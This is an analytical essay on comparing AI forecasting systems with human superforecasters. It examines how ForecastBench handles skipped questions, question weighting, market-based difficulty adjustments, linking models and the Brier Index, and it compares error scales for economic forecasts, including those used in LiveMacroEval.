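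Skipping questions also makes rankings hard to interpret. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus' bots ranked 33rd among 1,130 people in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament. That put it in the top 3%. The bot also ranked 33rd among the 54 forecasters who had answered more than 75% of the questions, which put it in the lower half of that group. Everyone who beat the bot was in the smaller group, so most of the people it beat had answered far fewer questions.

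ForecastBench requires systems to answer at least 95% of the questions, and the organisers fill in missing forecasts with 50%. If an event has a 50% chance, this does not worsen the score on average. If it has a 2% chance, the expected Brier score is 0.25, compared with 0.02 for the right forecast. A system that would otherwise score 0.08 but misses 5% of questions at random ends up with about 0.0885. This difference of 0.0085 is larger than the 0.0047 lead that Cassi AI's system had over the superforecasters on market questions in August 2026, so a software fault that causes missed questions could decide a close contest.

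Under the original, more generous rule, Karger and colleagues replaced a missing market forecast with the crowd's forecast on the due date, so that copying prices from the market websites would give no advantage. A system that left every market question blank would have received the market's score, which most entries still failed to beat in August 2026. The rule made little difference to the 2024 rankings because the top models answered every question.

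The superforecasters also had some choice of questions, while the AI systems had to answer every one. Each superforecaster received 20 random questions and could add others during the group stage. These assignments would have produced about four answers per question (39 × 20 / 200), but the average was eight, so panellists chose about half of the questions they answered. If they picked subjects they knew well, this would have improved the panel's median.

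### How much each type counts

If w is the weight on dataset questions, the overall difference between AI and humans is

D = w × D(dataset) + (1 − w) × D(market).

ForecastBench sets w to 0.5. The table shows the 2024 Brier scores with that weight and with every scored forecast counting equally. Each forecaster had 422 dataset forecasts and 76 market forecasts.

| Forecaster | Dataset | Market | Types weighted equally | Forecasts weighted equally |
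|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecaster median | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 | 0.111 |
| Public median | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 | 0.143 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 | 0.133 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the public are almost tied when the two question types count equally, but Claude leads by 0.010 when each forecast counts equally. Claude beats the public whenever dataset questions get more than about 55% of the weight. The superforecasters lead at any weighting because they were better on both types.

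Equal weighting keeps the more numerous dataset questions from dominating the overall score, but it makes that score depend heavily on a small number of market questions. By August 2026 the superforecasters had 57 resolved market questions and 521 resolved dataset forecasts, so each market question counted about nine times as much as each dataset forecast. The 521 forecasts came from about 110 questions, each with several resolution dates, so they provide less independent evidence than forecasts on 521 separate questions would.

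### One AI system on four question sets

In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) tested a system from the investment firm Bridgewater on several sets of questions. Several AI agents search the news and forecast separately, and a supervising agent investigates their disagreements. A final statistical step moves the combined forecast away from 50%, because the models tend to forecast too close to it. The table gives Brier scores.

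| Question set | Scored forecasts | AIA Forecaster | Superforecasters | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, original 2024 set | 498 | 0.1076 | 0.1110 | – |
| ForecastBench, as updated in August 2025 | 602 | 0.1099 | 0.1152 | – |
| Market questions from the original set | 76 | 0.0753 | 0.0740 | 0.0965 |
| Liquid prediction markets | 1,610 | 0.1258 | – | 0.1106 |

On the ForecastBench sets, the system's and the superforecasters' scores were statistically indistinguishable. Every forecast has equal weight in the result for the original set, so dataset questions make up 85% of it. If the two question types had equal weight, as they do on ForecastBench, the system's lead on that set would shrink from 0.0034 to about 0.0015.

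Alur and colleagues built the last set because they thought many benchmark questions, such as those about chess ratings and podcast rankings, were irrelevant to policy or economics. They took 322 markets on politics, economics and technology that resolved between 2 April and 23 May 2025, and left out sports and weather. They also excluded markets open for less than a week or with fewer than 5,000 contracts traded. The system forecast each market on five dates.

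The system's Brier score was 0.021 better than the market price's on ForecastBench's market questions but 0.015 worse on the liquid markets. The liquid markets were harder to forecast, but that explains only part of the reversal. The market's score was 15% higher there, while the system's was 67% higher. Prices may be more accurate in heavily traded markets. The ForecastBench prices were also about ten days old, so the system could use later news. It had also seen those prices, but it still beat the market without them, with a score of 0.085. The difference could also be partly luck, since one of the sets has only 76 questions.

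All four results are backtests, and Alur and colleagues estimate that 1.65% of the search results contained information from after the forecast date. A live test on 64 markets in August 2025 was too small to show whether the system or the market was more accurate. No superforecasters answered the liquid-market questions, so the system's loss to the market on those questions does not show that it would also lose to superforecasters.

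### Near-certain questions

About half of ForecastBench's market questions are priced within five points of 0% or 100%, where competent forecasters can differ only slightly. If an event has a 2% chance, a forecast of 4% adds just 0.0004 to the expected Brier score. When half of a question set adds almost nothing to the gap between two sides, a gap of 0.04 on the other half becomes an average gap of 0.02. People may be more willing to call the smaller gap a tie, even though the evidence that one side is better is no weaker.

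Near-certain questions can still worsen an overcautious forecaster's score. Alur and colleagues report that models often answer 95% when the outcome is already certain. If an event has a 99% chance and a model answers 90%, its expected score worsens by 0.0081. Doing this on half the questions would worsen the average by about 0.004, nearly the size of Cassi's lead.

*TimeSeek* (2026) compared ten models with market prices. On markets priced between 40% and 60%, seven of the models were more accurate than the price. On markets below 10% or above 90%, the models were less accurate than the price. When the Claude model in the test differed from the price by more than 20 points, it was closer to the outcome 81% of the time on the toss-ups but only 20% of the time on the near-certain markets. Even 20% is higher than those prices implied, because a forecaster who moves far from a calibrated price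 of 5% should be closer to the outcome only 5% of the time. But Claude's mistakes were so large that its average score on the near-certain markets was much worse than the market's.

Dominus found the same pattern in ForecastBench. Relative to the market price, the average entry scored 0.035 better on the least certain questions than on the most certain ones. Among the 90 strongest entries, the difference was 0.013, about three-quarters the size of the superforecasters' 0.0173 lead over the market. Using only the least certain questions would therefore make AI systems look better against the market.

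### Forecasting scientific advances

Questions about scientific discoveries test whether forecasters can anticipate something new. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, wrote questions about 4,760 published advances. For 100 of them, all in AI research, they compared people with GPT-4o and gave both the same evidence. People answered 73.0% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o. On multiple-choice questions about which technical approach would succeed, people got 67.0% right and GPT-4o got 40.0%.

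GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models do better on some of these tasks. On the full multiple-choice set, without the evidence, GPT-5.4 got 79.2% right and GPT-4o got 53.0%. But on the yes-or-no questions, GPT-5.4 got 49.1% and GPT-4o got 51.9%. The choice of field may also have affected the gap, since the models averaged 53.4% on multiple-choice questions about AI and 65.4% on those about environmental science.

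Temporal leakage may, unusually, have given the human participants an unfair advantage. Many of the advances were already public when they took part, so Wu and colleagues told them to skip any question about a paper or event they recognised. But someone who follows AI research would know which methods had since become popular, even without recognising a particular paper. The researchers acknowledge that some familiarity may have remained.

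The way the researchers wrote the yes-or-no questions may also have lowered the models' scores. They based the questions on published findings and altered some of the findings to make the answer No. One question asked whether researchers would show by December 2025 that a certain kind of opioid compound strengthened pain relief in mice without worse effects on breathing or the heart. GPT-5.4 answered No, partly on the grounds that such a specific finding was unlikely to appear by then. The correct answer was Yes, because the question came from a paper that reported the finding. Most predictions this specific would turn out to be wrong, but about 43% of the answers in the set were Yes, so sensible reasoning about base rates could lead a forecaster to the wrong answer.

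### Novel events or automatic questions?

Good Judgment argues that AI does best on questions that decision-makers seldom ask. It says its clients want forecasts about new geopolitical situations and emerging risks, where data are sparse and conditions change quickly. Nobody would hire superforecasters to predict a city's temperature next month, because meteorological models already do that. The company also considers some market questions to be effectively dataset questions, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

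Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in this argument. It is still right that matching humans on riot counts or share prices is little evidence that an AI can match them on whether a new government will survive. But it has published little evidence for its further claim that humans are better on novel questions. It reports that language models have not equalled superforecasters in its client work, but it describes the sample as small and gives no scores. Results on market questions supported the claim in April 2026 but not in August, when Cassi's system was slightly ahead. Good Judgment also quotes Warren Hatch's argument that machines are "backward looking by definition" when data are sparse. People learn from the past too, so this does not explain why they should do better.

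Software can write hundreds of questions every two weeks at little cost, which makes small differences in accuracy easier to detect. Nobody can choose individual questions to favour one side, and a public data series usually settles the answer without a dispute. Good Judgment objects that developers now know the templates and can train for them. The outcomes are still unknown, so a system that improves this way has learned to forecast those series, though the skill may not carry over to other questions. Many of the questions also depend on the same events, so a sharp fall in the stock market can make dozens of questions about whether share prices will rise all resolve No.

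Alexander writes that AI already equals or beats the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, and that researchers now need to learn how its accuracy declines on other kinds. One example is a conditional question, which asks how one event would change the chance of another. Good Judgment proposes a new contest in which public and private decision-makers nominate the topics and forecasters answer questions in several formats and over several time horizons. The organiser could limit hand-picking by drawing the final questions at random from the nominations. With about 100 yes-or-no questions, the contest could detect a large human advantage on novel events, but not one as small as the superforecasters' lead in 2024.

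## Can forecasters who answered different questions be compared?

On 16 July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench. The superforecasters had answered their questions in July 2024, while Cassi AI's system, the highest-ranked AI, answered its questions in 2026. No question appears in both sets, so the claim depends on a statistical adjustment for how hard each set was.

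In April the superforecasters were still clearly ahead on the leaderboard, with a Brier Index score of 70.9 (95% confidence interval 69.2 to 72.7) against 67.9 (66.9 to 69.0) for an earlier Cassi system. By July the institute could no longer statistically distinguish several AI systems from the superforecasters. Its tests for a difference in accuracy gave p-values of 0.41 for Cassi's new system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two submissions from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. All are above the usual threshold of 0.05, but a small sample can give a high p-value even when a real difference exists.

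The institute cautioned that its extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable over time, that the results may shift as more questions resolve, and that many of the confidence intervals overlap so much that the results fit parity better than an AI lead. It also promised a new round of superforecaster forecasts in autumn 2026, but had published no results from that round by early December. On 19 November, Alexander, who had recently talked to people at the institute, still cited the July announcement as the evidence from ForecastBench.

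### Why raw scores mislead

A Brier score usually depends much more on the question than on the forecaster. In the main test by Jenkins and Cardei, differences between questions accounted for 85.2% of the variation in scores, and differences between the seven models accounted for 0.5%. Seven models are too few to estimate the 0.5% figure well. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* also attributes 62% of the variation in its tests to question difficulty. People's average scores also depend on the questions. *An IRT forecasting model* points out that someone can appear more or less expert depending on which events they choose to forecast.

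ForecastBench's data show how much question difficulty can affect raw Brier scores. The market price scored about 0.034 on 200 market questions from two rounds in autumn 2025, compared with 0.100 on the superforecasters' 57 resolved market questions, so the 2025 questions were much easier. The earlier Cassi system scored about 0.032 on the 2025 questions, roughly level with the market. The superforecasters scored 0.083 on theirs, beating the market by 0.017, even though their average error was more than twice Cassi's.

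Scores can also mislead when question sets only partly overlap. The system described in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* scored 73.3 on the Brier Index over both autumn rounds. xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 70.5, but it had entered only the earlier round, which was harder. On the questions both systems answered, the gap fell from 2.8 points to 1.4 and was no longer statistically significant.

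### Subtracting the market's error

For market questions, the institute measures difficulty by the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due:

γⱼ = (mⱼ − oⱼ)²,

where mⱼ is the price for question j and oⱼ is the outcome. A forecaster's adjusted score is the average Brier score minus the average γ of the questions answered. For the superforecasters, this is 0.0830 − 0.1003 = −0.0173. A forecaster who scores 0.20 on a question that the market got badly wrong can therefore rank above one who scores 0.05 on an easy question.

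The institute can compare forecasters with no questions in common because every market question has a price, which can be treated as a forecast. It compares each side with the price on the questions that side answered, then compares the two differences.

### Linking forecasters through shared questions

Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty from the scores of everyone who answered them, using a model with one effect for each forecaster and one for each question:

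bᵢⱼ = αᵢ + γⱼ + εᵢⱼ.

Here bᵢⱼ is forecaster i's Brier score on question j, αᵢ is that forecaster's typical error, γⱼ is the question's difficulty and εᵢⱼ is whatever remains. The software finds the values of αᵢ and γⱼ that make the εᵢⱼ as small as possible overall.

Suppose a human panel answered two questions in 2024 and a new AI system answered two others in 2026. An older AI model answered all four.

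| Forecaster | Question 1 (2024) | Question 2 (2024) | Question 3 (2026) | Question 4 (2026) | Raw average | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human panel | 0.10 | 0.20 | – | – | 0.150 | 0.095 |
| Older AI model | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| New AI system | – | – | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.050 | 0.105 |

The new AI's raw average error is a third of the panel's. But the panel beat the older model by 0.04 on the questions they shared, and the new AI beat the older model by only 0.03, so the adjustment puts the panel 0.01 ahead. To adjust a forecaster's score, the evaluator subtracts the average difficulty of the questions that forecaster answered and adds the average difficulty of all four questions. Using the older model's scores as the difficulties, the panel's adjusted score is 0.150 − 0.190 + 0.135 = 0.095.

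Without the older model, the calculation would have no unique answer. An evaluator could rate both 2026 questions 0.10 harder and the new AI 0.10 better, and the formula would fit the scores just as well. If the new AI had also answered question 2, the evaluator could have compared it with the panel directly, though on only one question.

GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, shared no questions with the superforecasters, so the comparison between them ran entirely through intermediate models, as Bastani and colleagues acknowledged that October. Dominus reports that the institute stops using a model to estimate difficulty once it is more than a year past its training cutoff. By July 2025 at the latest, the institute would therefore have stopped using any model that took part in July 2024. Linking the superforecasters to a system from May 2026 takes at least two successive intermediate models,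 and probably more.

An evaluator could also use the two-way model on market questions and ignore the prices. Vaticinus Research, a developer of forecasting systems, shows in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) that with this model, subtracting the price's error first would not change the ranking. The price's error on a question is the same for every forecaster, so the question effect absorbs it. ForecastBench uses the two-way model for market questions on its Baseline leaderboard. On the Tournament leaderboard, where the superforecasters appear, it uses the price, because systems with search tools could have known the price when they forecast.

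The two methods also differ in stability. Dominus checked the published difficulties of 2,987 market questions over five days in August. None changed on the Tournament leaderboard, but all changed on the Baseline leaderboard as the model was re-estimated each night. New results from other forecasters can therefore change a forecaster's score under the two-way model.

### When the adjustment fails

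The two-way model assumes that a better forecaster has the same advantage on every question, and the panel's lead of 0.01 in the example above depends on this assumption. The older model's error averaged 0.19 on the 2024 questions, and the panel's was 21% lower. On the easier 2026 questions, the older model's error averaged 0.08, and the new AI's was 38% lower. If skill reduces error by a constant percentage, the new AI is the better forecaster. Neither assumption is obviously right. Item response models, such as the one in *An IRT forecasting model*, can allow some questions to separate good forecasters from bad ones more than others do, but they need more data because they have more quantities to estimate.

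The linking models also have to stay equally good over time. A language model without search knows less and less about current events, so it does worse on later questions even if they are no harder. Using it as a link makes new AI systems look better than they are. Suppose the older model in the table would have scored 0.04 and 0.08 on the 2026 questions with up-to-date knowledge. The new AI's true advantage over it would then be 0.01 instead of 0.03, and the panel's lead over the new AI would be 0.03 instead of 0.01.

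The one-year limit reduces this problem but may not remove it, because Zhang and Stadie found this kind of decline in most of the models they tested on ForecastBench market questions. The effect may be smaller on dataset questions, because the prompt includes a recent value of the series. Adding more linking models would reduce random error but would not help if they all became outdated together.

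On market questions, the adjustment works only if the market was as hard to beat in 2026 as in 2024. If traders had become better at forecasting, perhaps by using AI, an AI system that beat the market price by 0.02 in 2026 would be more skilful than a panel that did so in 2024. A change of 0.005 in the market's accuracy could create or erase Cassi's lead of 0.0047. There is no good evidence on whether the market has become more or less accurate, since a change in its average error could also come from harder questions.

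The two sides' questions also differ in how long they took to resolve. Some of the superforecasters' questions stayed open for up to two years. The name of Cassi's system, Cassi-2026-05-10, suggests that it first submitted forecasts on 10 May. If so, every market question counted in its score on 11 August had resolved within about three months. A forecaster who can beat the market over three months may not beat it over a year, and subtracting the market price's error does not correct for this.

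### How the Brier Index moved while the forecasts stood still

Kučinskas and colleagues explain that the Brier Index takes the square root of the Brier score because squared units are hard to interpret. When they wrote, the superforecasters' adjusted Brier score was 0.086. Its square root is about 0.29 in ordinary probability units, and subtracting that from 1 gives an index of 70.6%. A forecaster who gave 70.6% to every event that happened and 29.4% to every event that did not would get the same score. The index is not the percentage of questions answered correctly, since someone who gave 51% to every event that happened and 49% to every event that did not would be on the right side of 50% every time but score only 51%.

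In March 2026, Kučinskas and colleagues withdrew their claim that the index is strictly proper, but they calculated that the incentive to exaggerate is already very small with ten independent questions.

For market questions, the published index is

I = 100 × (1 − √(S + C)),

where S is the adjusted score and C is the average difficulty of all resolved market questions. Adding C puts the adjusted score back on the scale of an ordinary Brier score, since S alone can be negative. On 11 August the superforecasters had S = −0.0173 and C was 0.0769. The sum is 0.0596, its square root is 0.244 and the index is 75.6, which matches the leaderboard. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* gives the same formula and cites the institute's methodology report.

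The superforecasters' forecasts have not changed since 2024, and S changes only when another of their questions resolves. But C changes whenever anyone's market questions resolve. Dominus found that C rose by 36.9% between April and August 2026 because the newly resolved questions were harder for the market. The table shows the effect. The adjusted scores for the earlier Cassi system are calculated from its published index.

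| | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average difficulty of market questions (C) | 0.0561 | 0.0769 |
| Superforecasters, adjusted score | −0.0173 | −0.0173 |
| Superforecasters, index | 80.3 | 75.6 |
| Leading Cassi system, adjusted score | +0.0024 | −0.0220 |
| Leading Cassi system, index | 75.8 | 76.6 |
| Market price on the due date, index | 76.3 | 72.3 |

The superforecasters' adjusted score did not change and AI's improved by 0.024, but someone who looked only at the index might conclude that the superforecasters had become much worse and that AI had barely improved. The superforecasters' lead over the market also shrank on the index, from 4.0 points to 3.3, although the underlying difference was still 0.0173.

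The April value of C is less certain than the August one. Dominus took the August value from the institute's daily file of question difficulties but calculated the April value by assuming that the superforecasters' adjusted score was already −0.0173 in April. That cannot be exactly right, because one more of their questions resolved in July, but a single question out of 57 would normally change the average very little.

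An improvement of 0.024 in four months is surprisingly large. Bastani and colleagues had estimated that the best scores on market questions were improving by 0.015 a year, and at that rate it would take more than a year and a half to improve this much. The institute describes Cassi's changes since January as incremental, so some of the jump may be luck. The confidence intervals are consistent with this because they overlap slightly. Converted to adjusted scores, the earlier system's interval is −0.011 to +0.014 and the newer system's is −0.040 to −0.006.

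The overall score depends on whether scores are averaged before or after taking the square root. ForecastBench averages the adjusted Brier scores for dataset and market questions, then takes the square root. In April, the superforecasters had index values of 63.9 on dataset questions and 80.3 on market questions, and their overall score was 70.9. Averaging the two index values would have given 72.1. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* averages index values, so its overall scores are not comparable with those on the leaderboard, and the two methods can rank the same systems differently.

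The choice of scale also affects predictions about AI progress. In March 2026, Kučinskas and colleagues fitted a straight line to the best AI scores and projected parity with superforecasters in March 2027 using Brier scores, or May 2027 using the index. A straight line on one scale is a curve on the other, so the projected dates can differ. Both dates were later than the July 2026 announcement, but the announcement fell within both 95% intervals, which began in February and April 2026.

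### Simulations and a check on the human questions

The institute tested its adjustment on simulated forecasters whose true skill it knew. According to Dominus, the ranking by adjusted Brier score correlated at 0.91 with the true ranking, where 1 would mean an identical order. The correlation was 0.81 for Metaculus' Peer Score, 0.78 for a version of the Brier skill score and 0.64 for unadjusted Brier scores. Some simulations included disproportionately many questions for which the market's error was an unusually poor guide to how hard forecasters found them.

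This is good evidence that adjusting is better than comparing raw scores. It is weaker evidence about two forecasters who are ranked close together, because a ranking of hundreds can be nearly right overall and still have neighbours in the wrong order. The institute's analysis of real rankings found that about 70% of the systems in the top quarter stayed there after 50 days of results. An AI system first passed the superforecasters on market questions on 29 June, 50 days after the date in the name of Cassi's system. Cassi therefore seems to have taken the lead as soon as it was eligible for the leaderboard, when few of its questions had resolved.

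Dominus also tested whether the superforecasters' questions had helped or hurt them. The adjustment subtracts all of the market's error, which would be right if everyone's error rose as much as the market's on hard questions. In the data, when the market's squared error is 0.03 higher, the average entry's is only about 0.02 higher. Hard questions therefore improve the average entry's adjusted score without any additional skill. The market's average error was 0.0234 higher on the superforecasters' questions than on the full set. At the average entry's rate, this would have improved their adjusted score by about 0.008, more than the gap between them and Cassi.

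That figure probably overstates the problem. The market's error was high on some questions because it was unlucky, and other forecasters would tend to do well relative to the market on those questions. The average entry is also much weaker than the superforecasters. Dominus therefore grouped questions by how close the price was to 50%, which does not depend on the outcome, and used only the 90 entries that might be as good as the market. The superforecasters had more questions with prices in the middle and fewer that were nearly certain, but the effects of these differences almost cancelled out. Correcting for the mix changed their score from −0.0173 to −0.0179, so their questions had disadvantaged them very slightly.

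The check makes a large bias from near-certain questions unlikely. It cannot show whether the market was unlucky on these 57 questions, or whether it was easier to beat on some subjects. Dominus reports no similar correction for Cassi's questions, which matter just as much for the comparison. If the errors in the two scores are independent, their confidence intervals imply that Cassi could be ahead by as much as 0.029 or behind by as much as 0.020.

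### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment argues that the institute compared improving AI systems with a snapshot of human performance. The human forecasts have not changed since 2024, but this does not automatically favour AI. If the adjustment works, the comparison shows whether an AI system in 2026 is as accurate as the superforecaster panel was in 2024. The announcement makes a broader claim, since many readers will take "superforecasters" to mean the best human forecasters working today.

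Those forecasters may have improved. Bastani and colleagues noted that superforecasters could become more accurate by using language models, and Good Judgment reports that it already uses AI across its work. The 2024 panel worked with much weaker models than those now available, so a panel with current tools might do better. Its score, however, would measure the combined performance of people and AI.

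Good Judgment's April article also objects to the conditions of the 2024 exercise. About eight superforecasters answered each question, while even the company's basic client projects usually involve 16 or more. Those projects also use structured methods of combining forecasts, assign colleagues to challenge the group's reasoning, and update forecasts as news arrives. The number of people is probably the least important difference. If each person's forecast has an independent random error of 12 percentage points, doubling the panel from eight to 16 reduces the expected Brier score of its average forecast by only 0.0009, about a fifth of Cassi's lead on market questions. Shared errors would make the benefit even smaller. Better discussion and more updating could matter more, but nobody has measured how much they would have added in ForecastBench.

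The objection that the forecasters answered different questions is sound, and the institute raises it too. Good Judgment called the comparison "extrapolated, not head-to-head" in April, when superforecasters still led the leaderboard, so it was not simply reacting to a loss. But in the same article, the company described the superforecasters' lead of 80.3 to 75.8 on market questions as striking, and that lead came from the same adjustment. If the extrapolation is too uncertain to support a claim of parity in July, the size of the human lead in April was also uncertain.

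Evidence from shared questions makes it less likely that the adjustment produced the narrowing gap. Wilson reports that in Metaculus' contest, where humans and bots answer the same new questions, the Pros' lead fell from 20.0 head-to-head points per question in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer. Good Judgment's July reply cites Metaculus for the claim that Pros had led every season "by a large margin", which no longer describes the 2026 results. The backtest by Alur and colleagues also found that an AI system matched superforecasters on the original 2024 questions, though later information may have helped the system. Neither result shows that Cassi's system is as good as superforecasters, because Metaculus uses different people and questions, and Alur and colleagues tested a different system.

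### What a new superforecaster round could settle

If superforecasters and current AI systems answer the same questions by the same date, the institute can subtract one side's score from the other's on each question. It would no longer need linking models or have to assume that the market had stayed equally hard to beat. Karger and colleagues did this in the original 2024 comparison, in which superforecasters beat the best language model (p < 0.001).

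A new round would also test the adjustment. Suppose the adjustment, using only the 2024 human forecasts, puts an AI system ahead by 0.005, but the new panel beats that system by 0.010 on shared questions. The 0.015 difference could come from an error in the extrapolation, improvement among the superforecasters or, in part, luck. To separate these explanations, the institute could ask some members of the 2024 panel to take part again without AI tools and compare their results with those of colleagues who used them.

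Good Judgment warns that another round like the last one would "merely reset the clock". This is partly right, because the comparison would become an extrapolation again once newer AI systems answered new questions. The institute could avoid long gaps between direct comparisons by asking a smaller group of superforecasters to answer some of the questions every few months. Each round would allow a direct comparison with the AI systems of that time and give later comparisons a more recent human baseline.

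## How do the units of error affect a comparison of numerical forecasts?

Probabilities all lie between 0 and 1, so an evaluator can average Brier scores over elections and earthquakes without converting anything, but economic forecasts have no common scale. Suppose an AI system and a human panel each forecast two US statistics, inflation and the monthly change in payroll jobs. The AI misses the jobs figure by 40 thousand and inflation by 0.2 percentage points, while the panel misses them by 60 thousand and 0.1 points. Adding the raw numbers gives 40.2 for the AI and 60.1 for the panel, which makes the AI look more accurate. If the evaluator counts jobs in millions, the totals become 0.24 and 0.16, and the panel looks more accurate.

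Adding the two errors together implies an exchange rate between jobs and inflation. The AI's error was 20 thousand jobs smaller on payrolls and 0.1 points larger on inflation, so its total is lower only if one point of inflation counts for less than 200 thousand jobs. The raw sum, with payrolls in thousands, treats one point of inflation as equal to one thousand jobs, an unreasonable rate that results from the choice of units.

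A more sensible way to weigh payroll errors against inflation errors is to divide each by the usual size of a surprise, which is how far the published figure typically differs from what economists expected. If that is 80 thousand jobs for payrolls and 0.1 points for inflation, the AI's total is 40/80 + 0.2/0.1 = 2.5 and the panel's is 60/80 + 0.1/0.1 = 1.75. The panel wins because a one-point error on inflation now counts as much as an error of 800 thousand jobs on payrolls.

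### Ways to scale an error

On a single series, evaluators can use the absolute error |y − f|, where y is the outcome and f is the forecast. Its average, the mean absolute error, is in units that users understand. When errors are averaged across many series, the series with the largest numbers dominate the result. Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods*, cite a competition in which five of 1,001 series dominated the ranking of methods by squared error.

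A percentage error is 100 × |y − f| / |y|, where y is the outcome and f is the forecast. It is undefined when the outcome is zero and very large when the outcome is close to zero, as growth rates often are. It also depends on how an agency reports a figure. Forecasters of annual inflation already know 11 of the 12 monthly changes, so a miss of 0.2 points on the latest month is also a miss of about 0.2 points on the annual rate. The percentage error is 100% if the monthly rate is 0.2%, but about 7% if the annual rate is 3.0%.

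Percentage errors can also reward forecasters for answering too low. If sales will be either 50 or 150 with equal chances, a forecast of 100 has an expected percentage error of 67%, while a forecast of 50 has one of 33%. *Percentage and Relative Error Measures in Forecast Evaluation* shows that related measures can reward answers that are too low or too high. A "symmetric" version, which divides by the average of forecast and outcome, still treats errors in the two directions differently. If the outcome is 100, a forecast of 90 gets an error of 10.5% and a forecast of 110 gets 9.5%, although *Echo State Networks for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) describes the measure as treating both directions equally.

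Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed the mean absolute scaled error, or MASE, to avoid dividing by the outcome:

MASE = average of |y − f| ÷ average of |yₜ − yₜ₋₁| in earlier data.

The denominator of the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) is the average error of a naive forecast that repeats the last value. A MASE of 2 means that the forecaster's errors were, on average, twice as large as the naive forecast's past errors. *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error* (Franses, 2015) supports MASE because the measure fits the standard statistical tests of equal accuracy.

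The MASE inflates errors when a series was unusually stable in the past. If an interest rate moved by 0.02 points a month for years, a miss of 0.2 points counts as 10. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) also warns against comparing the measure across data with different horizons. For a series that moves at random, the typical error is about 3.5 times as large after 12 months as after one. If the denominator used monthly changes, even the best possible forecaster would therefore score about 3.5 times worse at 12 months than at one.

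Dividing by the usual surprise has a different weakness, which is that the scale depends on the economists' own record. Where they have been very accurate, a small AI miss becomes a large scaled error. A crisis can also distort the scale. If 189 payroll surprises were about 80 thousand each and one was 5 million, their standard deviation would be about 370 thousand, and ordinary misses would become very small scaled errors.

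The table applies these scales to the example, assuming that payrolls rose by 200 thousand and that the figures usually change by 100 thousand and 0.2 points from month to month.

| Scale | AI total | Panel total | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw errors, payrolls in thousands | 40.2 | 60.1 | AI |
| Raw errors, payrolls in millions | 0.24 | 0.16 | Panel |
| Percentage errors, annual inflation of 3.0% | 27% | 33% | AI |
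| Percentage errors, monthly inflation of 0.2% | 120% | 80% | Panel |
| Divided by the usual monthly change | 1.4 | 1.1 | Panel |
| Divided by the usual surprise | 2.5 | 1.75 | Panel |

The AI is better on payrolls and the panel is better on inflation on every scale, so the choice of scale only determines how much each result counts toward the overall comparison.

An evaluator can also avoid units by dividing one side's error by the other's. The AI's error was 0.67 times the panel's on payrolls and 2 times on inflation, for an average of 1.33. Dividing the panel's error by the AI's instead gives ratios of 1.5 and 0.5, which average 1 and imply a tie. Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, recommend a geometric mean, which removes this inconsistency. It is 1.15 for the first pair of ratios and 0.87 for the second, and both mean that the AI's errors are about 15%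 larger on average. The method still gives the two series equal weight, and it fails if either side's error is zero.

Davydenko and Fildes also give a real case in which whether human judgement appeared to help depended on the error measure. Managers at a consumer goods company had adjusted 4,779 statistical forecasts of product sales. The adjustments improved the median percentage error but worsened the average percentage error, even with the most extreme cases left out. They also improved accuracy on the measure that Davydenko and Fildes recommend.

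### Four scales in LiveMacroEval

In the LiveMacroEval contest, four AI agents updated their estimates of 16 US statistics every hour. Zhao and colleagues report a relative error for each series. They divide each forecast error by the average absolute value of the published figures and square the result. They do not use the total across series as their main score.

The main score starts with a standardised surprise, which is the agent's last estimate minus the economists' consensus, divided by the standard deviation of past surprises in that series. This is then multiplied by the series' usual effect on share prices, estimated from S&P 500 futures between five minutes before and 30 minutes after 2,163 past announcements. An inflation figure one standard deviation above the consensus lowered share prices by about 0.11%, while a payroll figure one standard deviation above the consensus raised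 them by about 0.05%.

The result is a predicted return r̂ for each announcement, which they compare with the actual return r. The consensus implies no surprise, so its predicted return is always zero. The score is

(C − M)/(C + M), where C = Σr² and M = Σ(r − r̂)².

A model that matches the consensus scores 0, and one that beats it scores above 0. GPT-5 scored +0.004, Qwen3-235B −0.028, Claude Sonnet 4.5 −0.029 and Qwen3-80B −0.122. GPT-5's score means its squared error in predicting returns was 0.8% smaller than the consensus's. The 90% confidence interval includes zero, so Zhao and colleagues describe the result as a tie.

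The upper limit of +1 is misleading, because share prices also move for reasons other than the published figure. If surprises explained 20% of the variation in returns, an agent that knew every figure in advance would score only about 0.11. Scores near zero can therefore hide larger differences in the accuracy of the estimates.

The fourth scale is the return from simulated bets on Polymarket. Every hour, each agent stakes $1 on the range that contains its current estimate of growth, inflation or unemployment. A winning bet pays more if the market gave that range a low probability. GPT-5 made the best contribution of the four agents on consumer prices under the share-price score, but it lost 40% of its stakes on inflation over two months. Its last estimate for March matched the published 3.3%, but its estimates had been in the wrong range for much of the preceding weeks. Although the consensus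 had small errors on unemployment, it lost every bet because a miss of a tenth of a point can lose the whole stake. A forecast can also win with a large error. The top range for March inflation was "2.8% or more", so an estimate of 5% would have won.

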